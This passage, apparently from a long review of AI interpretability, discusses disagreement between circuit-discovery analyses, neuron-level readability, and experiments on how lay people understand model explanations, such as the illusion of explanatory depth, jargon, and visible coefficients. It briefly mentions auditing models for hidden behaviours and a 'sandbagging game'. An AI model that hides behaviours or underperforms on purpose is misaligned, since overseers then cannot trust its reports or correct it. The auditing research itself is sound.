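Mahale also wrote separate statements for two kinds of reader. Those for overseers, the people who supervise a system, begin with where in the network the behaviour arises. Those for people affected by a decision begin with the part of the input that mattered most, because these readers are more likely to ask what in their application led to the result. Each kind came in three levels of detail.

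| Reader | Level of detail | Possible statements | Flip rate | Share of commonest statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Low | 2 | 39.5% | 72.9% |
| Affected person | Medium | 4 | 66.0% | 48.8% |
| Affected person | High | 8 | 67.4% | 47.9% |
| Overseer | Low | 3 | 57.3% | 47.9% |
| Overseer | Medium | 9 | 73.2% | 41.1% |
| Overseer | High | 12 | 76.8% | 41.1% |

None of the six statements reaches 80% agreement. The simplest statement for affected people comes closest, but mainly because it has only two options. Even if analysts chose between them at random, the flip rate could hardly exceed 50%, so 39.5% is about four-fifths of the maximum. The main statement for overseers has nine options and a maximum of about 89%, and its flip rate is also roughly four-fifths of that maximum. Making a statement vaguer leaves fewer ways to disagree but doesn't make the analysis behind it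 much more reliable.

The study measures whether the statements agree, not whether anyone understands them. A tenant might find "your rental history mattered most" clear and still receive the opposite explanation from an analyst who used different settings.

Even a stable statement about a model's internals might be of limited use to overseers. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that circuit discovery tends to produce findings such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together", when a developer looking for the cause of a failure needs something more specific. An auditor checking whether a model guesses applicants' ethnicity would also need more specific findings.

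### How far Mahale's result extends

The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models. Mahale planned to repeat it on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper appeared. Orgad and colleagues see simplified tasks and small models as a weakness of interpretability research in general, because findings from them may not carry over to realistic settings. The same concern applies to evidence against a method.

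Differences in circuit size also inflate the headline flip rate. The thresholds produced circuits of 10 to 10,000 connections, and circuits that different would be expected to lead to different statements. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. Random sets of connections of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model. Without the size correction, the random sets looked more consistent than the discovered circuits, but only because a large random set touches every component and so always leads to the same statement.

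The 27.5% figure averages very different cases. The circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all led to the same statement, but that is not very reassuring, because 10,000 connections are nearly a third of the network. Among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, two of equal size led to different statements about 45% of the time, judging by Mahale's numbers.

The sample was also uneven. One of the four metrics accounts for 52% of the surviving analyses because the threshold rejected almost none of the circuits judged by that metric but most of those judged by the other three. Mahale reported this imbalance but did not adjust for it. On the other hand, the study included only methods available in one software library, so it did not cover the full range of defensible choices.

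### When several explanations fit the same model

Two analysts can disagree about a model's internals without either having made a mistake, because the evidence may support more than one explanation. Researchers call such explanations non-identifiable. Méloux and colleagues, whose 2025 work Mahale builds on, concluded that the standards of mechanistic interpretability don't guarantee a unique explanation of a behaviour.

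Suppose a network has two separate routes for finding the right name, and it answers correctly if either one works. One auditor keeps only the first route, finds that it reproduces every answer, and declares it the circuit. Another does the same with the second route. If they had instead tested whether removing a route destroys the behaviour, neither route would have passed alone, and they would have had to report both. Two of Mahale's metrics correspond to these two tests, which helps explain why the choice of metric affected the statements so much.

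Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one that also matches its intermediate steps. The points card for the rental model gives the same decisions as the equation but never calculates a probability, so it fails the stricter test. They argue that a network's own computation provides a unique ideal explanation. If they are right, the auditors in the example could settle their disagreement by examining the whole computation and finding both routes. But current methods may not find that explanation, and Mahale's analysts would still need a way to tell which of their circuits was closest to it.

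The disagreement might also be harmless. In *Many circuits, one mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different structures that carried out the same computation. Auditors who reported different circuits like these would be describing one mechanism in two ways. Mahale considers this the strongest objection to the study and tested it by checking which individual prompts each circuit got right.

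On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right on 80% of prompts would agree on 68% of them by chance alone, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it was 0.015, so the circuits did not tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts and were not interchangeable.

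This answers the objection as Mahale framed it, but another remains. The smallest circuits, with ten connections, were right on about half the prompts, and they account for nearly a third of the analyses. A careful auditor might have rejected many of them as failed explanations instead of reporting them as alternatives to better ones. It would be more useful for an inspector to know how often two auditors would disagree after discarding such circuits, which the overall flip rate doesn't measure.

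### Neurons that are easier to read than expected

Part of the difficulty may come from the units that researchers chose to study. For years, many researchers considered individual neurons unreadable because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate these responses, which meant they were studying an approximation of the network.

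In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata splits each neuron's activity into a positive half and a negative half, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable.

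Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that expand from one meaning to related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think them unrelated. Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include.

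Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active for two unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it contributed the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

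An auditor most needs a second person to be able to check such a description. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on another Qwen model. They gave written descriptions of neurons to a separate AI model, which then predicted whether each neuron would fire in a given passage. That model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is easier than separating closely related topics, but a second auditor can repeat the test, and it can show that a description is wrong.

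A large network is hard to follow even if its neurons are readable, because there are so many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by researchers writing as inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep active for each token (a word or piece of a word) to predict almost as well. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Reading one description per second without a break, an auditor would need more than three days to cover the neurons the largest model needs for a single token. In Lipton's terms, the network would be more decomposable than previously thought, but no easier to simulate. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% claim itself.

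These findings don't resolve the disagreement that Mahale measured, because the circuits in that work consisted of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. Finer units might give auditors a common vocabulary, or just more choices to disagree about. They already help with some audits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. The method requires the original model, which the blue team in the sandbagging game did not have.

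Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains that the team used to try to break a network into readable components and describe how they all interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model took a particular unwanted action. Lindsey argues that this has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

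## Interpretability as understanding by non-experts

An applicant whom an AI system turns down for a flat needs an explanation they can understand without knowing about circuits or neurons. Interpretability in this sense, like auditability, depends on the purpose. An explanation that helps the applicant plan for next year may not help them find a flat this week.

### Understanding, satisfaction, trust and persuasion

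Non-experts' understanding of an AI system includes both what an output means and why the system gave it, and a person can understand one without the other. For example, a rental applicant may know that a missing rental history led to a refusal, but not whether the refusal covers a single flat or every flat the landlord owns. Another applicant may know which flats the refusal covers but not the reason for it.

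Liking an explanation is different from understanding it. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) lists several things that an evaluator can measure separately, including the user's satisfaction with the explanation, trust in the system, and mental model, which is the user's picture of how the system behaves. Users can report their own satisfaction, but an evaluator has to test their mental models, for example with knowledge questions. Trust should rise only when the system deserves it, so Mueller and colleagues count justified mistrust as a good outcome too. They also warn that the features that make an explanation persuasive can lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

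A tenant can understand a decision and still dislike it. Under the rental equation, an applicant with no rental history needs an income of three times the rent, while someone with two years of history needs only 1.8 times. A first-time renter who understands this may still be angry, trust the landlord less and reject the decision as unfair. People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, argues that people's sense of understanding often differs from their actual understanding.

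### Gist and exact detail

Broniatowski's report for NIST uses fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory, to explain what people do with a system's output. The theory holds that people store information in several forms at once. A verbatim representation keeps the exact detail, such as "a 38% chance of success". A gist is a simple representation of what the information means for a decision, such as "they won't take me". People form the two in parallel rather than working out the gist from the detail, so someone can remember the exact number without understanding what it means, or the reverse.

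According to the theory, people prefer to decide using the least precise description that still distinguishes their options. In Broniatowski's example, a beachgoer uses a rain forecast to choose between two beaches. If the chance of rain is 1% at one and 40% at the other, the difference between "essentially no chance" and "some chance" is enough to decide. If the figures are 30% and 60%, both beaches have "some chance", so the beachgoer needs the more precise comparison of "less" and "more". The exact figures might matter only if the drier beach is also a longer drive. The beachgoer also has to apply a value, such as the view that rain spoils a day at the beach.

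Most drivers need only the gist of the "check engine" light, which is to see a mechanic. Broniatowski adds that the mechanic needs a specialised tool to get a diagnostic code from the car, and training to read it. Showing the code on the dashboard would add detail without helping most drivers decide what to do.

In Broniatowski's medical example, a model estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's respiratory infection is bacterial, and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation of the mechanism would list the patient's symptoms and the model's weights, and show only how multiplying and adding them produces the percentage. The doctor would learn from an explanation of the gist that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, could cause side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. This connects the percentage to what the doctor and patient care about.

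Gists also contain a judgement. Broniatowski describes the chance that antibiotics would help as "virtually nil", but 5 to 10% of such patients would have a bacterial infection. Broniatowski accepts that an expert might prescribe antibiotics anyway, because the patient is especially susceptible or because it is better to be safe than sorry. The same percentage therefore supports two gists that lead to opposite decisions. Whoever writes the explanation chooses one, and a reader who never sees the percentage can't tell that there was a choice.

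People also differ systematically in how much detail they can use. Some of the differences are in skills, such as numeracy, which helps people make sense of percentages and fractions. Others are closer to personality, such as "need for cognition", which psychologists use a questionnaire to measure and which means how much a person likes mental effort. Within their own field, experts rely on gist more than novices do because they have learned which details to ignore, so people with more expertise don't always want more detail.

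Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability can apply to everyone, although one could be designed for an audience with a known range of skills. The points card might suit a numerate applicant, while another applicant would do better with "build up a rental history or look for a cheaper flat". Decades of experiments support fuzzy-trace theory, mostly on memory and decisions about risk, but Broniatowski calls the data applying it to AI explanations preliminary.

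### Why this rather than that

Other research concerns what people want to know when they ask for an explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complains that most work on explainable AI relies on researchers' own intuitions about good explanations, and argues that the people who know a model best are poorly suited to judge whether an explanation helps lay users.

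Miller's first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they only ask "why?" Miller calls the alternative the foil, and in the rental case the foil determines the answer:

- Why me and not Mia, who earns the same but has rented for two years? Because of your rental history.
- Why me and not Omar, who has never rented either but earns 3.5 times the rent? Because of your income.
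- Why this flat and not the one at 800 a month? Because of the rent.

All three answers are true. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper on the same research, cites the philosopher Peter Lipton for the point that contrastive questions are often easier to answer. The explainer only has to find the difference between two cases and can ignore every cause they share. But an explainer who guesses the wrong foil gives a true answer to the wrong question. The landlord's letter suits an applicant who is thinking of Mia, but it would baffle one who is thinking of Omar, who got a flat with no rental history.

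People also expect explanations to be selective. Miller reports that they rarely want the complete cause of an event and instead make a biased selection of one or two causes from a potentially enormous number. By this standard, a letter that gives a single reason is normal, and the landlord's letter is weak only because it selects the reason that takes longest to fix.

People find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Miller finds that a statistical generalisation explains an event poorly unless it comes with a cause for the generalisation itself. This makes trained models hard to explain, because they often contain only statistical patterns. Broniatowski imagines a person explaining a refusal by adding that people without a rental history have no experience of paying rent on time. That is more satisfying than "the weight on rental history is 0.6", but nothing in the model's equation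 supports it. Someone who wants to explain a model's decision with a cause may have to find one outside the model or invent one.

Finally, an explanation has to fit what the recipient already knows. Miller describes explaining as a social act in which people adapt what they say to what they think the other person believes. Broniatowski cites a review by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, which found that people also use explanations to draw general principles, relying heavily on prior knowledge. That knowledge can be limited, and *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay explanations of how the world works as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. A student may not know whether living in a university hall counts as rental history, and would then not know what to do next even after reading the letter carefully.

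### The illusion of explanatory depth

Keil adds that most people overestimate their own understanding. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Keil published with Leonid Rozenblit in 2002, on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
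2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Other researchers later calculated an effect size of 0.49 from two of the studies, meaning the average rating dropped by about half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random "before" rating would be higher than a random "after" rating about 64% of the time. The illusion is therefore common, but many people don't show it on a given item.

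Ratings do not fall for every kind of knowledge, as they should if a hard writing task just made people feel modest. Gaviria and Corredor report that people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, state the 2002 result more strongly, saying that there was no illusion at all for procedures. People also did not overrate themselves only because they expected no test. According to Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post that quotes the 2002 paper, a warning that a test was coming made the drop in ratings smaller but did not remove it.

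Researchers have since found the illusion in children and adults, and in novices and experts. It applies to the effects of public policies as well as to devices. Education doesn't reliably protect against it. In one study, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree, but not how well they could explain everyday things such as wifi.

Nobody has settled what causes the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor tested 255 students on historical events. They expected a larger illusion for topics that people feel they ought to know about, especially under mental strain. Neither factor had a direct effect, but an exploratory analysis linked a larger illusion to poor performance on the memory tasks that created the strain.

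One popular extension of the research has failed to replicate. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became less politically extreme after trying to explain how policies work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, that did not find the key effects. These failures concern political views and do not cast doubt on the original drop in self-rated understanding.

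However, the experiments measure only one kind of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to pair a phone with it, not learn about radio waves. Most people who overrate their knowledge of how a zip works can still use one. The illusion is therefore a good reason to doubt recipients who believe they know why a system gave an output, but a weaker reason to doubt that they know what to do next.

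### Empty reasons at a copying machine

An older experiment suggests that people may respond to the form of an explanation and ignore its content. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked 120 people who were about to use a copying machine in a university library to let them go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

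| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |
| Both together | 37.5% of 40 | 50% of 40 | 62.5% of 40 |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script in which any reason earns agreement. For a large favour, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason, so people were apparently paying attention to what the reason said.

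The samples are too small to support much. For small favours, 14 out of 15 people agreed after an empty reason and nine out of 15 after no reason, so the famous effect is a difference of five people. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, calculates this difference as 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. When small and large favours are combined, the difference shrinks to 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The post also lists writers, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described the result as if almost any reason works on anyone.

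*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by Folkes, conflicted with the original result. It used the same set-up with different reasons and found that people were less willing to help someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said they felt really sick. People who ignored the content of reasons would not have made that distinction. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that became famous.

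The paper's second experiment used letters, so it is closer to the tenant's case. The researchers posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors and 40 other people in Manhattan. Among the doctors, 11 of 20 returned it when the covering letter followed a familiar pattern, such as a polite request with a signature, compared with 6 of 19 when it didn't. The other recipients returned it slightly less often when the letter followed the familiar pattern.

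Both experiments measured compliance, and nobody asked the participants what they had understood. Even if the results are right, they apply mainly to small requests. An empty reason might satisfy someone who wonders why an app recommended a film, but Langer and colleagues would expect a person who has just lost a home to pay closer attention to the reason.

### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

A 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues provides better evidence that bad explanations can satisfy people. Participants read descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Some explanations also mentioned brain areas, which had no bearing on the logic. Lay readers and neuroscience students found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience, but experts did not.

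*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 participants. One item was about why some sweets give off sparks when crushed. The circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A second version added colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves" to the sentence, and a third replaced the plain words with such terms. Other participants read minimal explanations, or complete ones that covered every step from cause to effect.

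The table gives the change in average rating, in points on the rating scale, compared with the version without jargon. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from zero.

| | Circular | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, jargon added | +0.68 | −0.02* | −0.08* |
| Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | +0.40 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility, jargon added | −0.10* | −0.60 | −0.55 |
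| Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.83 |

Jargon made an explanation more satisfying only when the explanation was circular, and it never made one easier to comprehend. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. Readers rated circular explanations with jargon as having fewer gaps, which accounted for much of the rise in satisfaction. Invented terms also raised satisfaction, although readers could not have learned anything from a meaningless word such as "dryholysis", which replaced "hydrolysis" in one item. Jargon made the source seem more expert too, but it did this even for complete explanations, which it did not make more satisfying, so perceived expertise can't fully explain the effect.

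The effect is modest, and the participants had nothing at stake. But it replicated across several versions of the experiment, including one that presented the explanations as social media posts. A landlord's letter could easily contain similar language, such as "Your tenancy-stability index was below threshold," which restates the refusal in technical terms.

Asking people to explain the phenomenon themselves weakened the illusion. Afterwards, their satisfaction with circular explanations that used jargon fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with those without jargon rose slightly. A follow-up question that could be answered only from the complete explanation had a similar effect. Both exercises helped people judge the explanations better, though neither taught them anything about sweets.

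### What a feeling of understanding is worth

If people overrate their grasp of mechanisms and find empty technical terms satisfying, then their saying that they understand an explanation is only weak evidence that they do. As an invented example, suppose that half of a landlord's applicants understand their letters, that 90% of those who understand say they do, and that 70% of those who don't understand also say they do. Of 100 applicants, 45 would say correctly that they understood and 35 would say so mistakenly. An applicant who says "yes" would therefore have a 56% chance of having understood, only slightly higher than the 50% for applicants overall.

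A "no" is more informative than a "yes". Five applicants who understood would say "no", as would 15 who didn't, so there is a 75% chance that an applicant who says "no" did not understand. A company that surveys its customers should take reports of confusion seriously and treat high approval as almost no evidence that they understand.

In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, people found circular explanations more satisfying when jargon replaced plain words, even though they rated them less comprehensible. "Could you follow this?" is therefore a better survey question than "Were you satisfied with this?", although people may overrate themselves on both.

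*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make explanations easier to get, partly because people may believe that an authoritative source has explained something deeply when it has not.

### Five tests of lay understanding

Since self-reports are unreliable, an evaluator should give recipients tasks that require them to use the explanation. Five such tasks can be ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

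**Restating the explanation** is the easiest test. The applicant reads the letter, puts it away and describes in their own words why the landlord refused them. This catches people who misread the letter or couldn't understand it. But fuzzy-trace theory predicts that someone can remember the exact words without the gist. A reader can also restate a circular explanation as easily as a good one.

**Predicting the output** requires applying the explanation to new cases. It resembles Lipton's simulatability, except that the recipient may use any rule of thumb that gives the right answer. A reader of the letter would probably infer that the landlord accepts people with a rental history and rejects those without one. Here is how well that rule predicts the output for four invented applicants.

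| Years of history | Income divided by rent | Score | Model's decision | Reader's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | Reject | Reject |
| 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Accept | Reject |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.9 | Reject | Accept |

The reader gets two out of four right, which is the average score from tossing a coin. An evaluator has to allow for luck when setting a pass mark. On ten cases, random guessing has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right and about a 1% chance of getting at least nine. The cases should also include as many acceptances as rejections. If a landlord rejects nine applicants in ten, someone who always predicts "reject" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the decisions.

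**Saying what would change the output** reverses the task. The recipient knows the result and has to find an input that would change it. The letter almost states one answer, so a fair test would ask about changes it doesn't mention. It could ask whether six months of rental history would have been enough. The answer is no, because the score would still be −0.2. It could also ask whether a cheaper flat would have helped, which the applicant can't tell from the letter.

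**Noticing an error** requires comparing the explanation with the facts. Broniatowski points to press reports of rental applications that failed because of mistakes in people's records, so the skill matters in practice. Suppose an applicant has rented for three years, but a clerk has recorded none. The applicant can spot this mistake at once from the letter, which cites rental history. Now suppose a first-time renter earns 3,200 a month, but the clerk types 2,300. For a flat at 1,000, the correct score is 0.2, which means acceptance, but the typing error lowers it to −0.7. If the landlord sends the same letter about rental history, the applicant will find it accurate and have no reason to suspect an error. An evaluator could insert errors of both kinds and count how many of them recipients catch. Mueller and colleagues describe a related test, in which people list reasons why a system might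 fail.

**Contesting a decision** is the most demanding, because the recipient needs a reason why the result is wrong, not just unwelcome. An applicant who has never rented but has paid a mortgage on time for ten years could reasonably object that landlords ask about rental history to find out whether people pay reliably, and that the mortgage shows this just as well. To make this objection, the applicant needs to know the purpose of the input as well as its effect on the score. The evaluator should judge whether the objection, if true, would be a good reason to reconsider, rather than whether the landlord does reconsider, since a landlord can ignore a good argument.

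Recipients of the letter about rental history would do well at restating and badly at predicting, and whether they noticed an error would depend on where it was. A single score would hide these differences. Tests are more useful when their tasks match what recipients need to do. A driver who sees a warning light only needs to know whether to stop the car or book a garage, so testing whether they can predict when the light will come on would be pointless.

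### An explanation that satisfies everyone

Suppose the landlord replaces the letter with this one: "Our system compared your profile with thousands of successful tenancies, and your tenancy-stability index was below the level we require." Every applicant who receives it reports being satisfied, but none can predict decisions better than by guessing. The letter would still be a perfect explanation if satisfaction were the standard.

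The letter doesn't help non-experts understand the decision. Applicants could restate it, but they couldn't tell which changes would help, notice a wrong figure, or object to anything specific. They could give up on this flat and look elsewhere, but they could have done that after a bare refusal. A fair test compares people who get the explanation with people who get only the result, or an empty reason like the one at the copying machine. If the explanation leaves recipients no more capable than either of the other groups, it has added nothing to their understanding, however much they like it.

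Successful prediction isn't enough for understanding either. Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, imagines a detector that lights up red for things of a certain kind, called Fs. Its owner could sort everything perfectly into Fs and non-Fs, but the label would mean nothing to them if they didn't know what follows from being an F. The landlord could build such a detector as a web page, where applicants enter their income, rent and rental history and see a red or green light. With practice they might predict the colour every time, but they still wouldn't know what to do about a red light unless someone had told them whether it means a final refusal, a request for a guarantor or a staff review.

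## Experiments on people who are shown how a model works

The landlord's web page shows applicants a red or green light but not the calculation behind it. Publishing the rental equation would produce lay understanding only if applicants could do something useful with it. Researchers have tested this by showing people a model's workings, or a summary of them, and measuring what they can do with the information.

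### One model, presented in four ways

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in the United States for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated the selling prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same flats, the same eight facts about each and, for all but one flat, the same prediction from the model. The presentation varied only in whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether its coefficients (the weights on each fact) were visible.

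People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients had this formula in front of them:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The formula gives a price of $816,000 for a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and one bathroom, and $1,516,000 for the same flat with three bathrooms. Few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat, but the amount the formula adds for each bathroom doesn't depend on the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented the three-bathroom flat to see which participants would correct this mistake.

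In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats whose real prices they learned. For each of 12 new flats, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The first ten of these new flats were ordinary, and the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case Manhattan prices had confused the first group.

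Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give test statistics rather than effect sizes for most comparisons. Converting the statistics gives these approximate differences, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks differences too small to distinguish from zero.

| Comparison | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output: visible two-feature model against the other three | 0.9 better | 1.0 better | – | – |
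| Following the model on ordinary flats: visible two-feature model against hidden eight-feature model | under 0.1* | under 0.1* | under 0.1* | – |
| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat: visible coefficients against hidden | 0.2 worse | 0.3 worse | under 0.1* | 0.4 worse |

The first row shows a clear success for the short formula. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the short formula would predict the model better than a random person from the other groups about 74% of the time. But the benefit depended on the formula being short. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst of the four groups at predicting the model, behind even those who saw no coefficients.

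Being able to predict the model did not change how closely people followed it. On ordinary flats the model was more accurate than the people using it, so following it would have made sense. In the first experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one (an effect size of 0.23), but their estimates were no closer to its predictions. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was close to zero (0.07).

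Surprisingly, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom flat (third row), so they corrected the error less. The effect is modest, at 0.3 standard deviations. A random person from the hidden group would correct the error more than a random person from the visible group about 58% of the time. For a milder case, a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ reliably in how far they departed from the model.

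Having the model's predictions mattered much more than seeing its coefficients. In the first experiment, people with any version of the model did about 1.1 standard deviations better on ordinary flats than people with no model. But they did about 0.6 standard deviations worse than the no-model group on the flat with two bathrooms, which the simpler model overpriced by $541,000.

### Did the coefficients overload people?

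Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. Someone busy with coefficients may not notice that a flat has three bathrooms and only one bedroom. They also suspected anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already considered. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess about the model's output still on the screen. People who knew the short formula guessed the output well, so their guess for the three-bathroom flat was, like the model's, far too high.

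The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order. Participants priced all 12 flats before they heard of any model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If the model predicts $1.1 million, one person might raise their estimate from $900,000 to $1 million while another starts at $1 million and stays there. Both final estimates are $100,000 below the model's prediction, but the first person has a weight of advice of 0.5 and the second has a weight of zero. By this measure too, people gave the visible two-feature model no more weight than the hidden eight-feature one. They also gave a "human expert" about as much weight as a model with the same predictions.

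This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the three-bathroom flat's price as well as anyone else. Overload could explain this, because participants had already looked at each flat without coefficients to distract them, but anchoring could explain it equally well, because the number on the screen was now their own first estimate.

The fourth experiment distinguished between the two explanations. All 800 participants were given the two-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. They were not asked to guess the model's output, so they had no such guess to anchor on. Half of them also saw a red warning whenever a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the error, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, so anchoring on the guess can't have been the whole cause. With the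 warning, the difference between visible and hidden coefficients was no longer statistically significant.

The warning entirely removed the disadvantage of visible coefficients for the original three-bathroom flat. For the second odd flat in this experiment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning reduced the disadvantage from about 0.35 standard deviations to 0.16, a reduction small enough to be due to chance.

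Overload may also be the wrong explanation. The two-feature display added only three numbers to the screen. If the amount of information were the problem, people should have corrected errors less well with eight features than with two, but the researchers saw no strong sign of that in their earlier experiments. Seeing the sum may instead make a price look justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each do come to $1,050,000. A warning would help against that as well. The experiments give good evidence that visible coefficients drew attention away from the flat itself, but weaker evidence that there were too many of them.

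The researchers, however, found the coefficients very useful. They could see that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they knew which flats it would misprice. The same display therefore supported an audit but hindered lay users, who had a different task and 12 flats to work through.

An early version of the third experiment showed a benefit for lay users too. Participants priced each flat just before seeing the model's prediction for it, and those with the visible two-feature model were soon giving first estimates close to the predictions they hadn't yet seen. They had apparently learned the model's prices per bathroom and per square foot. The researchers redesigned the experiment to prevent this, but it suggests that people can learn a rule from a model if the rule is short enough.

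### Understanding that shrinks when people see their results

Few deployed models are as simple as a two-feature formula, so companies often show users feature attributions instead. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether SHAP values produce an illusion of explanatory depth. Participants played private lenders on a website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest, a model that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Red shading marked facts that raised an applicant's predicted risk above the average of 32%, and blue marked facts that lowered it. Participants could point at a cell to see by how much.

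Forty people took part with a researcher present, and another 107 took part online without one. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Stage | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
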